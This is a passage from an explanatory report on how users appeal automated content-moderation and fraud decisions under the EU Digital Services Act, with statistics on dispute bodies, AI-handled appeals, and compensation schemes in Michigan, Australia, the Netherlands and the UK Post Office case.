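A platform that restricts somebody's content or account must give its reasons and explain how to challenge the decision. The user then has at least six months to complain to the platform for free. Article 20 of the act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires the platform to reverse its decision without undue delay if the complaint shows that it was unjustified. The platform must send a reasoned answer either way. Qualified staff must supervise these answers, which the platform may not produce solely by automated means.

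The wording doesn't clearly require an employee to read every complaint, so a platform could argue that its staff supervise the answers by checking a sample. For ordinary customer contact, a separate rule in Article 12 requires platforms to offer users a means of communication that doesn't rely solely on automated tools, according to the text in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter III*.

The user can also go to court, or to an independent dispute body certified by a national regulator. As Prighter explains, these bodies charge users nothing or a nominal fee, and can charge the platform no more than their costs. Users who lose don't have to reimburse the platform unless they clearly acted in bad faith. CTU's *Out-of-court dispute settlement body*, a guide from the Czech regulator, gives the time limit for a decision as 90 days, or 180 for complex cases. The dispute bodies' decisions are not binding.

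### Complaints that platforms decide

In the DSA's first two years, users appealed 165 million decisions to the platforms that had made them, and the platforms reversed 30% of those decisions, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). These figures leave out decisions that nobody appealed, so they can't be used to calculate what share of all decisions users appealed.

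Kieran Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* compiles the very large platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025. Platforms reversed their decisions, at least in part, in 39% of the 45.3 million complaints with a published outcome, but the rate varied enormously.

| Platform | Complaints | Reversed at least in part |
|---|---|---|
| SHEIN | 514,510 | 93.5% |
| Google Shopping | 2,259,329 | 90.3% |
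| Amazon | 427,067 | 67.1% |
| TikTok | 15,411,338 | 46.2% |
| Snapchat | 130,767 | 11.8% |
| YouTube | 7,012,932 | 9.6% |

The shopping services reverse most of the decisions that people challenge. They may be removing many honest listings, or sellers may be winning by supplying a document that was missing the first time, in which case the original decision may have been reasonable on the evidence available at the time. The figures also cover every kind of rule and include some complaints from people who want a platform to remove something, so they don't measure how often platforms wrongly accuse people of fraud.

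On YouTube, 9.6% of appeals succeed, far below the 67% of copyright disputes that uploaders win. The cases differ, but so do the procedures. YouTube reviews its own decision in an appeal, while in a copyright dispute the accuser has to defend the claim or lose it. If Dorota's marketplace had to justify each ban within 30 days or lift it, many more honest sellers would return, along with some fraudsters.

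The approval rate can change depending on which appeals are counted. Automattic, the owner of Tumblr, approved 42% of the user appeals it received, according to its *Appeals by Reporters*. The figure is 47% when duplicates are excluded.

The DSA also lets platforms temporarily stop processing complaints from users who often make clearly unfounded ones. YouTube imposed 1.5 million such suspensions in the half-year, more than 90% of the total for all the platforms in Kieran Maynard's data. Some limit is reasonable, because fraudsters can file appeals in bulk. But an honest user who gets an uninformative refusal may well repeat much the same argument and risk being counted as an abuser.

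### Outside dispute bodies

Few people take their case outside the platform. In the second half of 2025, users filed 14,989 disputes with outside bodies, about one for every 3,000 complaints that the platforms decided. Eder, Russo and colleagues, in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, count nine such bodies in eight countries, and Coimisiún na Meán announced another certification in June in *Second Out-of-Court Dispute Settlement Body in Ireland certified* (2026).

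The Appeals Centre received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, and about half were eligible under its rules. Decisions took 65 days on average. The Centre covers six social media services and no marketplaces, so Dorota would have to find another appeals body.

Users won 88% of the Appeals Centre's roughly 10,300 decisions, mostly by default. If a platform doesn't supply the disputed content within 30 days, the Centre can decide in the user's favour without reviewing the case. It did this 7,378 times. Where it could review the content, it overturned 59% of the platforms' decisions, and that figure includes disputes from people who wanted harmful content removed.

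More than 5,000 disputes over suspended accounts were eligible, but by the end of March the Appeals Centre had reviewed the evidence in fewer than 150. It overturned about 35% of those suspensions, so about 50 people, or 1% of those with eligible disputes, had won a ruling based on evidence. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 cases. The overturn rate for suspensions in general may be higher than 35% if platforms more readily supplied files that supported their decisions.

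Platforms sometimes say they cannot find the content, or send only the text of the user's profile. According to *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes*, YouTube did not cooperate at first, saying the Appeals Centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed to share users' data. The two have since signed a data-sharing agreement.

The Appeals Centre overturned 19 of the 33 removals it reviewed under platforms' fraud rules, and 36 of 45 decisions to leave up content that somebody had reported as a scam. These samples are small and include only cases people chose to bring, but they suggest that platforms remove some honest posts and miss real scams.

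A ruling helps only if the platform acts on it. Eder and colleagues report data from User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin where two of them work. TikTok handled the content as User Rights recommended in about 90% of cases, and Meta did so in 13%. Those rates include rulings in the platform's favour. Users got what they had asked for in 69% of TikTok cases and under 7% of Meta cases. The Appeals Centre cannot give comparable rates because platforms often don't tell it what they did after a ruling.

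Settling a dispute before any ruling may be the most practical result. User Rights sends the user's explanation to the platform, which can reconsider immediately, and 36% of completed cases ended this way. The share was more than half at one platform and about 2% at another. When a case is settled early, the user avoids most of the delay, and the dispute body doesn't need to see the platform's file.

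### Appeals handled by AI

The two roommates who sold stickers of people's pets spent four days in chats and three hours on hold before they reached a human at Meta. The agent appeared to be locked out of the case herself and escalated it, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press. Nine days later Meta refused the appeal, apparently after another automated review. The next agent had no record of the case and said the account was permanently gone, but Meta eventually restored it.

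Talking to a person is therefore not the same as having a person review the case. The agent was no more useful than a chatbot because she had neither access to the file nor the authority to change the decision.

Jasmine Ault, a marketing professional in Toronto, lost her Facebook and Instagram accounts in September 2026. SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026), which summarises Canadian news reports, says that Meta closed her appeal within minutes and did not let her file another. She then paid US$14.99 for a subscription that she believed included human support. She got another chatbot, which closed her request because she had reached a limit on "support interactions". Meta has not said which rule she broke. She suspects that somebody tried to hack her account.

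Sharon Jamison, an Amazon customer near Toronto, lost the ability to order after she bought a portable air conditioner that she had previously ordered and cancelled. She could reach only chatbots and automated replies. She thinks the repeat order triggered a fraud check, though Amazon has not confirmed this. Foran (2026), in *She wanted to know why she was banned from Amazon*, reports that the company restored her account and apologised after a television station asked about it. She also got a $200 gift card.

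The reporters picked these cases because they had gone wrong, so the cases don't show how often AI rejects a good appeal. Some of the details also come only from the customers. A refusal within minutes suggests that nobody studied the evidence, but a slow answer can be automated too.

The DSA's appeal rules would not have helped Ault, Jamison or the sticker sellers, who live in North America, but the rules do apply in Portugal, where Camille Hanson has her English-teaching business. Under them, qualified staff should have supervised Meta's answer to her appeal, and Meta should have told her about outside dispute bodies. Meta may have been entitled to rule out another internal review, but the DSA gave her other options.

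There is a good case for using AI in appeals, because it can answer at any hour, in many languages, and can read invoices that a hurried reviewer would skim. In the ByteDance trial, a language model was more precise than the ordinary human reviewers. An honest seller might well prefer a quick AI decision, with the option of a human review afterwards, to a wait of several months.

An AI that decides appeals must consider information the original system didn't have. If it reads the same file and agrees with the original system 95% of the time, it will restore only about 500 of the 9,950 honest sellers, even if all of them appeal. A better system would ask Dorota for her explanation, and pass her case to a person if it would still reject her appeal.

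Hackers can exploit an AI that restores accounts too easily. Constantin reports that in May 2026, hackers used Meta's customer-service chatbot against 34,000 Instagram accounts. An institution should therefore test its appeal system with deceptive appeals as well as honest ones.

### How people experience appeals

Being able to appeal doesn't necessarily make a decision feel fairer. In *"At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants"* (2020), Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios ran a large online experiment in which participants contested a social media platform's decision through different kinds of appeal. Participants given any of these appeals did not see the system as fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy than those given none. In their written appeals, many objected to the platform's use of automation or its inconsistency as well as to the decision.

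In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita and colleagues (2023) asked participants about invented loan decisions. Participants thought the procedure was fairer when applicants could contest the decision, but human oversight made no measurable difference. By contrast, people who chose between review processes in *What's the Appeal?* (Lyons and colleagues, 2022) preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick answer.

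These experiments measured opinions, and most participants had not lost their income. They don't show which kind of appeal corrects the most mistakes. To find that out, an institution could randomly assign appellants to different procedures and have independent investigators establish the truth in a sample of cases from each group.

### Why small actors appeal less or fail more

The Appeals Centre publishes its results by platform and policy, but not by account size. The reasons to think small actors do worse therefore come mostly from individual cases and the economics of appealing.

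Even a free appeal takes time. Suppose it takes six hours, the seller values each hour at €25, and the chance of success is 60%. Filing is then worthwhile only if more than €250 is at stake (€150 ÷ 0.6). Dorota would appeal over her €6,200, but a seller with €200 frozen would not. If the marketplace wrongly froze €200 from each of 10,000 such sellers, it could hold €2 million without receiving an appeal.

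The break-even amount also depends on the seller's expectations. If sellers believe they have only a 10% chance of winning, it rises to €1,500. A marketplace known for ignoring appeals will therefore receive fewer of them, and might take this as a sign that its decisions are good.

Appeals can burden one group more than another even when each appeal takes the same effort. Barrainkua, De Toni and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden*, argue that a fair comparison must also count how often each group is wrongly rejected. On Dorota's marketplace, the false positive rate is 4% for small sellers and about 0.255% for established ones. If every wrongly flagged seller spent six hours on an appeal, the average time spent across all honest sellers would be over 14 minutes for small sellers and 55 seconds for established ones.

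The small seller's appeal probably takes longer. A large retailer has staff who keep its paperwork in order and have dealt with the marketplace before. Dorota may have bought some of her broken accordions for cash from people who gave no receipt.

Language is another obstacle. The Appeals Centre considers content in most EU languages but accepts forms in only seven, which don't include Romanian, Greek or Portuguese. Hungary's dispute body works only in Hungarian.

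People also have to know that a dispute body exists and choose one that accepts their kind of case. Courthouse News reports that most of the Appeals Centre's early disputes involved Facebook and Instagram, partly because Meta makes the route to it easier to find. User Rights rejected 4,281 of the 8,749 cases it received in 2025 as inadmissible, about half of those rejections because the cases fell outside the DSA's dispute rules. The Appeals Centre excludes hacked accounts, impersonation, copyright and child abuse material, so it would have turned away Shokin's copyright dispute even if she had lived in the EU.

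A contact inside the company can help someone bypass the appeals process. A big advertiser may have an account manager to call, but Shokin and Jamison needed a journalist's help.

Small businesses can also run out of money before they get an answer. In *Cash is King* (2016), Farrell and Wheat of the JPMorgan Chase Institute found that the median American small business in their bank data had enough cash to cover 27 days of normal spending. If a penalty stopped all of that business's income, its cash would run out 38 days before an average Appeals Centre decision. A larger firm that also sells through its own shops could keep trading while it waits.

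## Compensation, liability and public audits of errors

If Dorota wins her appeal, the marketplace reopens her shop and releases her €6,200. She has still lost the sales she would have made while the shop was closed, and some of her eleven buyers have probably cancelled. If she borrowed money to pay her rent, she also owes interest on the loan.

A fraud accusation can last longer than the penalty. Gilman points out that an accusation is now a permanent data point that can limit someone's access to housing and jobs. In Michigan, people whom the MiDAS system had falsely accused lost homes to foreclosure and cars to repossession. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that people were still failing credit checks years later, and that many had spent their refunds on legal fees for their appeals.

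When an organisation corrects someone's data, EU data protection law generally requires it to tell everyone it sent the wrong data to. The marketplace should also correct the label on Dorota's case in its training data. Otherwise it will train its next model to classify shops like hers as fraudulent.

### Compensation in Michigan

Michigan refunded money it had taken, but the *Bauserman* lawsuit, which began in 2015, also sought compensation for the harm. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court limited the lawsuit to people from whom the state had first taken money on or after 9 March 2015, because state law allowed only six months to bring such a claim. MiDAS had started in October 2013, so the limit excluded people who lost money in its first 17 months.

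According to MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024), the agency first estimated more than 40,000 people had been affected, but only 8,205 were eligible, and 3,206 of them filed claims. After lawyers' fees and other costs, about $13.2 million of the $20 million settlement was left, or roughly $4,100 per claimant. The lawyers said everyone eligible would get back more than the state had seized. The payments include extra awards for 969 people who had suffered hardships such as eviction or bankruptcy. These awards averaged $4,131, which is very little for the loss of a home. The Michigan Attorney General (2023) said the settlement "cannot undo the hardships these residents faced."

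Nakeya Brown drove from Florida to object to the settlement. The authorities had first seized her tax refund in April 2015, after the cut-off date, but a judge in an earlier benefits hearing had found that she left her job voluntarily, which she denied. The court said it had no power to change the earlier ruling, so she received nothing.

### Compensation in Australia

Robodebt's victims received about A$112 million in 2022 from a first settlement, on top of refunds. The royal commission then revealed that officials had tried to mislead investigations into the scheme, and the victims' lawyers successfully challenged the settlement. *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (Garbutt-Young) reports that the Federal Court approved another A$475 million in compensation in June 2026. About 125,000 of an estimated 450,000 affected people had registered. The compensation would average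 A$3,800 per registered person, before deducting the share of the company that financed the case. The company has appealed over its payout, according to *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* (Caulfield, 2026).

Claimants could choose between a fixed payment and an individual assessment. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) proposed fixed payments of A$750 to A$1,750 for most people who had paid unlawful debts. An individual assessment could award up to A$50,000 for an injury such as a psychiatric illness, but required medical evidence. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says the fixed payments should arrive by March 2027 and the first individual payments are due in mid-2028. People with the most serious harm will therefore wait longest, until about nine years after the scheme ended.

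The settlement excludes people who supplied their own income details after receiving a Robodebt letter, if the government then used only those details to calculate the debt. Some of them probably did owe money, but they went through the same ordeal. Anyone who missed the registration deadline also gets nothing.

### Compensation in the Netherlands

The Dutch government has paid far more per person. By the end of 2025, it had recognised 43,753 parents as victims of the childcare benefits scandal, according to the Vaste commissie voor Financiën's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a set of ministry answers to parliament. Each receives at least €30,000, and the average after a full assessment is about €40,400. The government also cancelled victims' public debts and paid their arrears on many private ones. The whole operation had cost about €6.9 billion by the end of 2025.

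A quick first check, meant to get money to victims early, wrongly turned away 14,805 parents whom the full assessment later recognised as victims, about a third of all those recognised. Courts have set the agency a deadline for deciding a case 17,937 times, and it has missed 14,083 of those deadlines.

Parents whose losses were greater can apply for more. One foundation that handles these applications completes about 300 a month and would need to complete at least 675 to meet the government's end-of-2027 target, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). The amount may also depend on the route a parent chooses. In a document published by Officiële bekendmakingen, members of parliament asked why the foundation's awards averaged €72,937 and those of an older committee €26,000. The two may have handled different kinds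 of cases.

The scheme may also have paid many people who were not victims. Seven people closely involved told the newspaper *NRC* that the ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026). If they are right, nearly half of the recognised parents did not qualify, at a cost of at least €600 million. Officials had ignored internal warnings about this, and the extra cases delayed help for real victims. The ministry replied that nobody could know the number without reassessing every file, and it does not plan to ask for the money back.

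Dutch courts are still deciding who counts as a victim. On 25 November 2026, a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of one wrongly accused parent, as the news site Blik op nieuws reports in *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden*.

| | Michigan | Australia | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| People compensated | 3,206 | About 125,000 registered | 43,753 recognised |
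| Average payment | About $4,100 | At most A$3,800 (second settlement) | About €40,400, before extra damages |
| Payment dates | 2024 | 2022, then 2026 to 2028 or later | From 2021, with extra damages due by the end of 2027 |
| Main people left out | Those who lost money before March 2015 | Those who did not register in time | Those still disputing a rejection |

### The Post Office and the presumption about computers

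The British Post Office scandal involved faulty accounting software, not AI. Subpostmasters are self-employed people who run small post office branches under contract. From 1999 their branches used Horizon, a Fujitsu system that sometimes showed that money was missing when it wasn't. By 2015 courts had wrongly convicted more than 900 people of theft, fraud or false accounting, mostly in cases brought by the Post Office itself.

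Two rules made it very hard for subpostmasters to defend themselves. Their contracts required them to cover any shortfall, and the courts presumed that computers worked correctly unless there was evidence to the contrary. Until 1999, English law required prosecutors who relied on computer records to show that the computer was working properly. Parliament repealed this requirement because it had become impractical as computers spread, and the courts went back to presuming that computers were reliable.

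In theory, the accused could rebut the presumption, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held most of the evidence. Lee Castleton, a subpostmaster in Yorkshire, defended himself in a civil case over a £25,859 shortfall. He asked for records of other subpostmasters' calls about technical problems, which numbered at least 12,000 a month. The Post Office's solicitor considered the request too burdensome. Castleton lost, and £321,000 in legal costs bankrupted him.

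The presumption also invites the base-rate fallacy, because most of the shortfalls that software reports can be false even when it is right about most branches. Suppose that in one year Horizon falsely reported shortfalls at 55 of about 11,000 branches, and correctly reported them at 11 others where staff had stolen money. It would have been right about 99.5% of branches, but 83% of the shortfalls it reported would have been false.

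In 2019, 555 subpostmasters won a High Court ruling that Horizon contained bugs. They settled for £58 million, but legal costs left them with £12 million, or about £21,600 each. Courts had overturned about 100 convictions by February 2024. Parliament then quashed the rest in England, Wales and Northern Ireland with a single law, and Scotland passed a similar one. Quashing convictions by law may have cleared a few guilty people, but it was much faster than hearing hundreds of appeals. Government schemes have since paid more than £1 billion in compensation.

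The presumption was still in force in January 2025, when the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change it. Having to prove that every phone and breathalyser worked would slow the courts down, because almost every trial now includes some computer evidence. A reasonable compromise would be to require anyone relying on the software to disclose its known faults and error reports first. If a prosecutor used an AI system's fraud finding as evidence, the accused would also need its error rates.

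### Why claims against platforms usually fail

A government needs a legal basis for taking somebody's money, while a platform can usually rely on its contract. The terms often allow it to suspend an account on suspicion alone, so a mistaken suspension doesn't necessarily breach the contract. American platforms' terms also commonly require private arbitration and forbid class actions, which makes a small claim hardly worth bringing.

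Even a successful claim may be worth little because the terms cap the platform's liability. Amazon's seller agreement, for example, has limited this liability to the fees a seller paid over six months. Suppose Dorota's marketplace has the same cap and charges a 10% fee, and her 12 sales in six months came to €18,000. She could claim no more than €1,800 in damages, however much business she lost. Her claim to the €6,200 is probably stronger, because that money is already hers.

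In the United States, platforms can also rely on Section 230, a 1996 law under which they may not be treated as the publisher of content someone else provided. Courts have applied it to decisions to remove content as well as decisions to leave it up. In 2020 a federal appeals court relied on it to reject a claim against Facebook by Jason Fyk, whose pages the company had removed or restricted.

Section 230 does not protect what a company itself says about someone. In 2023 an appeals court allowed the software maker Enigma to sue Malwarebytes, a competing security company, for false advertising after Malwarebytes labelled Enigma's programs as threats. The same court held in *Calise v. Meta* (2024) that Section 230 does not block claims that a platform broke its own promises. Users can rely on this ruling only if the platform promised them something, such as a human review before any ban.

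European law is somewhat more favourable. The Digital Services Act and the GDPR both let people claim compensation for damage caused by a breach, though claimants must prove the damage. In 2024 an Amsterdam court ruled that the social network X had broken both laws when it secretly limited the reach of Danny Mekić's account. Regulators can also challenge platforms' terms. In 2019, under pressure from Germany's competition authority, Amazon accepted liability to sellers for intentional and grossly negligent harm and promised 30 days' notice before most account closures.

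The lawsuits by two precious-metals dealers against Bank of America and JPMorgan Chase concern frozen money and blocked payments, so Section 230 is unlikely to matter much. American law protects banks that report suspicions to the government, but that protection probably doesn't cover telling other customers that a business is fraudulent, as Bullion Trading alleges Chase did.

### Auditing a random sample

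Compensation depends on somebody finding the mistakes, and most wrongly penalised people never appeal. A random audit can estimate the number of mistakes. The institution selects some flagged cases at random and investigates each one fully before penalising or clearing the person, although it can hold suspicious payments in the meantime. Investigators should ask each person for an explanation, look for evidence outside the original file, and reach a conclusion before they see the fraud score.

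Even a small audit would have revealed MiDAS's errors. The state later reversed 85% of the unappealed findings that the computer had made alone, so a random sample of 50 of those findings would have contained about 42 wrong ones.

A larger sample is needed to compare groups. If a share *p* of the sampled cases turn out to be honest, the 95% margin of error for a sample of *n* is about:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

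Dorota's marketplace flags 9,720 small sellers and 4,730 established ones. Suppose it investigates 400 of each.

| | Small sellers | Established sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Honest sellers found in the sample | 326 (81.5%) | 172 (43%) |
| Margin of error | 3.8 points | 4.9 points |
| Estimated wrong flags in the whole group | About 7,920 | About 2,030 |
| Estimated false positive rate | 3.8% to 4.2% | 0.23% to 0.28% |

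The last row divides the wrong flags by the number of honest sellers in each group. The marketplace doesn't know that number exactly, but fraud is so rare that using all sellers gives almost the same result. The audit takes 1,600 hours at two hours per case, while reviewing every flag for ten minutes would take 2,400. Splitting each group into new and old accounts would double the work if the marketplace wanted equally precise figures for all four subgroups.

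Some cases will remain unclear, and the marketplace should report them separately. If 300 of the 400 small sellers were honest, 60 were fraudulent and 40 were unresolved, the honest share could be between 75% and 85%, before allowing for sampling error.

American states already do something similar under a federal programme, Benefit Accuracy Measurement, which has them investigate random samples of the unemployment claims they deny as well as those they pay. The Digital Services Act requires many platforms to publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is, but it doesn't require them to break these down by the size or age of the account. An average would hide that small sellers at Dorota's marketplace are about 16 times as likely to be wrongly flagged. Fraudsters would learn very little about avoiding detection from error rates for such broad groups. An outside auditor should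 choose the sample, because the institution has an interest in finding few mistakes.

### Fixed payments for wrongful penalties

One way to avoid years of arguing about losses is to pay everyone who was wrongly penalised a fixed sum, without asking for proof of what they lost. This would especially help new businesses, which have no earlier sales to prove what a ban cost them.

Compensation would also make institutions more careful. The invented platform that loses $25 for each wrongful ban and $500 for each missed fraud has a threshold of 4.8% for banning a seller. If it had to pay $400 more for each wrongful ban, the threshold would rise to 46% (425 ÷ 925). But if only one in ten wrongly banned sellers got the payment, its expected cost would be $40 per wrongful ban, and the threshold would be 11.5%. A regulator could fix this by charging the platform for all the wrongful bans estimated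 in an audit, and using the money to find and pay the people affected.

If the marketplace banned all 9,950 honest sellers it flags, it would owe them about $4 million, or only $4 for every seller on the site. It would probably pass some of this on in higher fees. A small marketplace with a few hundred sellers might find the audits harder to afford than the payments.

Fraudulent claims are a more serious problem, as the Dutch scheme suggests. A €30,000 payment gives people a strong reason to lie, and the government had to judge tens of thousands of old cases under political pressure to be generous. A payment of a few hundred dollars would attract fewer false claims, especially if it came automatically after a successful appeal or audit, with no separate application. Some fraudsters would still win appeals and collect the money. Stricter checks would stop more of them but would also turn away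 more real victims.

Institutions might also respond by tolerating more fraud, which often harms small actors too. The payment should therefore apply to bans and long freezes, but not to document requests or holds of a few days. The marketplace would then have a reason to try these milder measures first, which stop much of the fraud.

The most troubling objection to compensation is that a platform that has to pay whenever it admits a mistake has a reason to admit fewer, and might reject valid appeals to save $400 each. An outside body should therefore decide disputed cases, and an institution that refuses to hand over its file should lose by default.

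A fixed sum will also be far too small for some people. The parents who lost their homes or their health needed much more than a standard payment, so accepting one should not prevent anyone from claiming their full losses later.
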